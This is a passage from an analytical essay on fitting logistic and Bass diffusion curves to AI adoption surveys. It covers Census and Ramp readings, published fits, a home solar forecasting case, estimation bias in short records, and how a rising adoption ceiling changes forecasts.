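A regression estimates the three coefficients, and some algebra turns them into p, q and K. The estimate of the ceiling, K, depends mostly on the last term, which stays small for years. With p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and a ceiling of 100%, that term lowers new adoption at the 10% mark from 6.5 to 6.1 percentage points a year, a difference small enough that ordinary survey error could hide it.

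When data are scarce, some researchers start with parameter values from curves fitted to similar products and adjust them as more data arrive. For AI, the result would depend largely on whether they thought it resembled the spreadsheet or the electric motor.

### Two Census readings

The Census Bureau's broader question found 17.3% of American firms using AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, 0.88 years later. With a ceiling of 100%, the left side of the logistic equation rises from −1.56 to −1.12, so

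b = 0.44 / 0.88 = 0.50 a year.

At that speed it reaches zero in late 2028, and the 10–90 time is nearly 9 years. The table shows the same calculation for two lower ceilings.

| Ceiling | Speed (b) | Midpoint | 10–90 time (years) | Forecast for October 2027 | Forecast for October 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | August 2025 | 3.2 | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.69 | October 2026 | 6.4 | 33% | 47% |
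| 100% | 0.50 | Late 2028 | 8.7 | 35% | 71% |

All three curves pass through both readings exactly. In late April 2026, halfway between the two readings, the curves differ by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the noise of a single survey, but their forecasts for 2030 differ by 41 points.

The shorter 10–90 time here measures the approach to a lower ceiling, so it doesn't mean a bigger upheaval. At its fastest, adoption rises by about 9 percentage points a year with a 50% ceiling and nearly 13 with a 100% ceiling.

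The readings in between don't fit a logistic or Bass curve, whatever the ceiling. The six-survey averages for 2026 grew by 6%, then 10%, then 12% over successive 12-week periods, whereas percentage growth on either curve always falls. Fitting software left to choose the ceiling would therefore set it to the highest value allowed. Even with the ceiling fixed at 100%, the first two averages give a 10–90 time of 15 years and the last two give 7 years. Firms' thresholds are unlikely to have become that much more similar in six months. Better models, copying, marketing or survey error could each explain the change.

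The same two-point method gives different results when applied to other surveys. The next table shows the results for the share of businesses on Ramp that pay for AI and the share of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs.

| Series | First and last readings | 10–90 time if the ceiling is 100% | 10–90 time if the ceiling is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms (Census) | 17.3% to 24.6% in 0.88 years | 8.7 years | 7.2 years |
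| Businesses on Ramp | 45% to 55.9% in 0.83 years | 8.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Workers | 33.3% to 45.2% in 1.75 years | 15.3 years | 8.6 years |

The ceiling matters most for Ramp's adoption figure, which is already close to 60%. If that figure were still around 56% in a year, the lower ceiling would look much more likely.

Joining two series that use different survey questions can distort the fitted curve, even though a longer record should constrain it better. Anthropic (2025) gives the Census figures from the older, narrower question as 3.7% in fall 2023 and 9.7% in early August 2025. With a ceiling of 100%, these imply a 10–90 time of about 8 years. Fitting one curve from the 3.7% to the 24.6% of October 2026 would give about 6 years, because the fit would include the jump caused by the new wording.

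### Published fits

Roman and Bertolotti note that few researchers have built quantitative models of how AI spreads. One study they cite applied the Bass model to American AI patents and found that life cycles differed between fields of AI.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, fitted logistic curves to two records of AI's spread. The first was McKinsey's company survey, with nine yearly figures from 2017 to 2025. The fitted curve had a speed of 0.25 a year, or a 10–90 time of about 18 years, with an R² of 0.70. The second was the weekly average share of American job adverts on Indeed that mention AI, from 2019 to 2026. Its curve had a speed of 0.13 a year, a midpoint in 2030 and a 10–90 time of about 34 years, with an R² of 0.39.

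Neither result is much use as a forecast. An R² of 0.70 is low for an adoption curve (Griliches's were all at least 0.89), and Gupta and Kumar accept that adoption in the McKinsey survey didn't follow a clean S-curve. The nine years also include the release of ChatGPT, so one curve covers both older kinds of machine learning and generative AI. The job adverts measure demand for people with AI skills, and a firm that gives its staff a chatbot may never place such an advert.

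To project the effects of AI agents on jobs, Gupta and Kumar chose a speed of 0.85 for the San Francisco Bay Area instead of using either of these speeds. They treated 0.25 as a lower bound and took an upper bound of 2.1 from the research company Gartner's prediction that the share of business software with built-in agents would rise from under 5% to 40% in a year. Because the upper bound is itself a forecast, it can't confirm their projection.

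The paper's stress test varies the assumed speed of adoption and counts how many of 236 occupations pass a "moderate risk" score in the Bay Area by 2027. The share is 2.5% at a speed of 0.40, 71% at 0.85, and 87% at 1.20. The ranking of cities hardly changed, so the model may be of some use for predicting where effects come first, but the timing depends almost entirely on the assumed speed.

Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, accounts for the mixture of technologies by using a separate logistic curve for each of three waves of AI. Barr warns that a single curve has a "low ceiling bias", because a curve fitted to one wave leaves out the next. This is the same mistake as treating the plateau between two humps of thresholds as the final level of adoption.

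Successive curves describe the history better but are even harder to estimate. Three waves have nine unknowns (a speed, a midpoint and a ceiling each), so fitting them to nine yearly figures like McKinsey's would leave no data to test the fit. Barr instead sets the numbers largely by judgement, for example making the third wave 30% less steep than the second because AI agents could still do little unsupervised. The resulting curves can be used to score companies, but they can't show how fast those companies are adopting AI.

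### A forecast for home solar panels

Early forecasts of solar panel adoption can be checked against later installations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Bass curve to 33 quarters of installations in Austin, Texas, up to early 2012. The curve's predictions for each of the next five quarters were off by 47% on average.

The eight years of data covered only an early stage of adoption, and the record had not yet taken on the S-shape needed to fit the curve. The fitted values of p and q put the peak of new installations 24 years after the start, three times the length of the record.

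A model of individual households did much better, with an error of 16%. It used the cost and likely savings of a system for each house, the number of installations within a mile, and households' expectations about future prices. Leaving out the nearby installations raised the error to 38%.

More detail alone doesn't make a forecast accurate. When Souyris and colleagues made neighbours' influence grow with the logarithm of the number of installations instead of in proportion to it, the same model missed by 55%, more than the Bass curve did. They chose between versions partly by how well each predicted those five quarters, so the chosen version's 16% error may understate how far it would miss on new data. Someone forecasting AI adoption in 2026 can't yet compare models this way, because the outcomes aren't known.

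### Why short records mislead

The solar forecast failed in a common way. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the Bass model to data on 12 innovations as they added later observations. On average, when observed adoption was 10% higher, the estimated ceiling was about 5% higher and the estimated imitation parameter, q, was about 10% lower. The estimated ceiling was often close to the last observed total, which implied that adoption was nearly complete.

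They found a similar drift in simulated data that did follow a Bass curve, so a wrong model can't be the whole explanation. With short, noisy records, least squares could put the ceiling 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high. In the earlier example with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, errors of that size would shorten the estimated 10–90 time from 9.5 years to 7.8. A forecaster would expect adoption to be faster than it was and to stop sooner.

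Raising every estimated ceiling would not always correct for this. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the drift can go the other way when adoption has a longer late tail than the Bass model allows. They also tried a more flexible curve on 12 real records. Its forecasts were better than the Bass curve's at one period ahead, but they got worse more quickly at two and three periods ahead.

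Better software may help a little. Langrené and colleagues cite research in which genetic algorithms, which search by repeatedly combining and altering the best guesses so far, gave unbiased estimates from sales before the peak. Such a search is less likely to settle on a poor curve when a better one exists. But when ceilings of 50% and 100% fit equally well, as in the Census example, no search can identify the right one.

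### One curve from several causes

Even a complete adoption record with a known ceiling may not show why adoption took the path it did. Bemmaor (1994), in *Modelling the Diffusion of New Durable Goods*, showed that differences between buyers can produce the same curve as the Bass model. The model's coefficient q therefore may not measure copying, even though it multiplies the share who have already adopted.

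Suppose each firm has its own level of reluctance, w, and the probability that it has adopted by time t is

(1 − e^(−bt)) × e^(−w e^(−bt)).

A higher w delays adoption, and nothing in the formula depends on what other firms do. Now suppose reluctance follows an exponential distribution, so that many firms have a little and a few have a lot, with an average of m. Averaging over all firms gives

A(t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + m e^(−bt)).

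This is exactly the Bass curve, with b in place of p + q and m in place of q/p. The curve for p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 could therefore describe firms that each decide without regard to what the others do. A firm less reluctant than 90% of the others would have an even chance of adopting within about three years, and a firm more reluctant than 90% of the others would have an even chance within about nine.

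Marketing can also produce a curve that looks like copying. Suppose AI companies spend a fixed share of their revenue on advertising, and revenue is proportional to the number of adopters. If each dollar of advertising raises every remaining firm's chance of adopting by the same amount, that chance is p + cA, where c is the effect of advertising. This is the Bass model with c in place of q. In later work on how doctors took up a new antibiotic, Van den Bulte and Lilien found that the apparent contagion disappeared once they accounted for drug companies' marketing.

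A close fit is therefore weak evidence for any one cause. For example, *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) found that logistic and Bass curves described the growth of home solar outside Austin equally well, and needed separate tests to look for the mechanisms behind it. Young's tests for different kinds of copying wouldn't establish what drives AI adoption, because AI models change every few months.

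The cause of an adoption curve affects how adoption would respond to a shock. Suppose a price cut leads an extra tenth of all firms to adopt AI. If the curve came from firms copying each other, those adopters would lead others to follow. If it came from differences in reluctance, their adoption would not influence other firms, and many of them would have adopted soon anyway. Two economies with identical adoption records could therefore respond very differently to the next big improvement in AI.

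### A ceiling that moves

All these methods assume one product with one adoption ceiling. Firms that rejected AI in 2023 turned down a tool that could draft text, but by late 2026 they can choose an agent that carries out a day's work. A fitted ceiling of 50% therefore means only that half of firms would never want the product as it existed in the period the data cover.

Roman and Bertolotti let the ceiling rise. In their model, a technology grows logistically towards a ceiling K,

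dA/dt = b × A × (1 − A/K),

while K increases as related technologies develop. They use it for long-run trends in computing and language models, but it can also describe firms.

Suppose b is 1, which would give a 10–90 time of 4.4 years with a fixed ceiling, but the ceiling rises by 5 percentage points a year. Adoption soon settles a little below the ceiling and rises with it. When the ceiling is at 40%, adoption is at about 34%, and a year later it is at about 39%. Firms in this example adopt AI soon after it becomes useful to them, and adoption rises slowly because AI improves slowly. An analyst who assumed a fixed ceiling of 100% would calculate a 10–90 time of about 20 years and might wrongly conclude that firms are very slow to change.

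If a new AI model then raised the adoption ceiling from 40% to 80% at once, adoption would rise from 34% to about 53% within a year, but the fitted curve would still predict 39%. Smooth adoption in the past is therefore poor evidence that a large jump in capability would have a gradual effect.

Logistic and Bass curves also cannot show a fall in adoption, such as the brief one among American workers in late 2024. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, propose a model in which use out of curiosity fades while use that saves time grows, so adoption can dip before a lasting rise. The dip among workers might have followed this pattern or been sampling error, and one quarter of data is too little to tell which.

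The ceiling also depends on the definition of adoption. Nearly every large company may end up using AI for something, while deep integration could level off at a much lower share. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) classed 11% of these large American companies as having AI deeply integrated into their business processes in 2025, and another 10% as using it to produce goods or deliver services. Neither share measures AI's effect on output. The companies with deep integration showed signs of a J-curve in their profits, but little effect on productivity.

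### Data that would separate the causes

Researchers could also separate these explanations by combining records of the same firms over time with data on what each firm paid, saw and needed when it adopted AI. The table lists a pattern to look for under each explanation.

| Main reason adoption is spread out | Pattern in firms' records |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds | Firms with similar work switch after the same model release or price cut, wherever they are |
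| Copying | A firm switches sooner when something unrelated to its own needs leads a competitor to switch |
| Marketing | Adoption rises where and when AI companies advertise, even if no firm's neighbours have switched |
| Slow installation | Firms decide to use AI long before most of their staff do |

Several of these could be true at once, so the records would have to cover all of them together, and over a long period. In the Austin study, the estimated influence of each nearby installation on suburban households fell by about four fifths as Souyris and colleagues extended the record from 26 quarters to 36. Stopping at 26 would have made copying among those households look far stronger, even with data on every house.

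Experiments need less time because they assign the intervention at random. Alpay and Alpay report one in which 850 users received an AI tool either as a separate program or built to varying degrees into software they already used. Use grew about twice as fast among those with the most built-in version. They don't name the company, and they test much of their theory on invented data, so the figure deserves little weight. But an AI company could easily repeat the experiment on a larger scale, which would show how much of the delay comes from the effort of switching.

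None of this would reveal the ceiling, because firms' plans for the next six months are weak evidence about adoption in 2030. The Census Bureau could also ask firms with no plans to use AI what AI would have to do, and at what price, before they would use it. Their answers would be rough, and some firms would change their minds, but the answers would still be better evidence about the top half of the curve than any fit to the bottom quarter.
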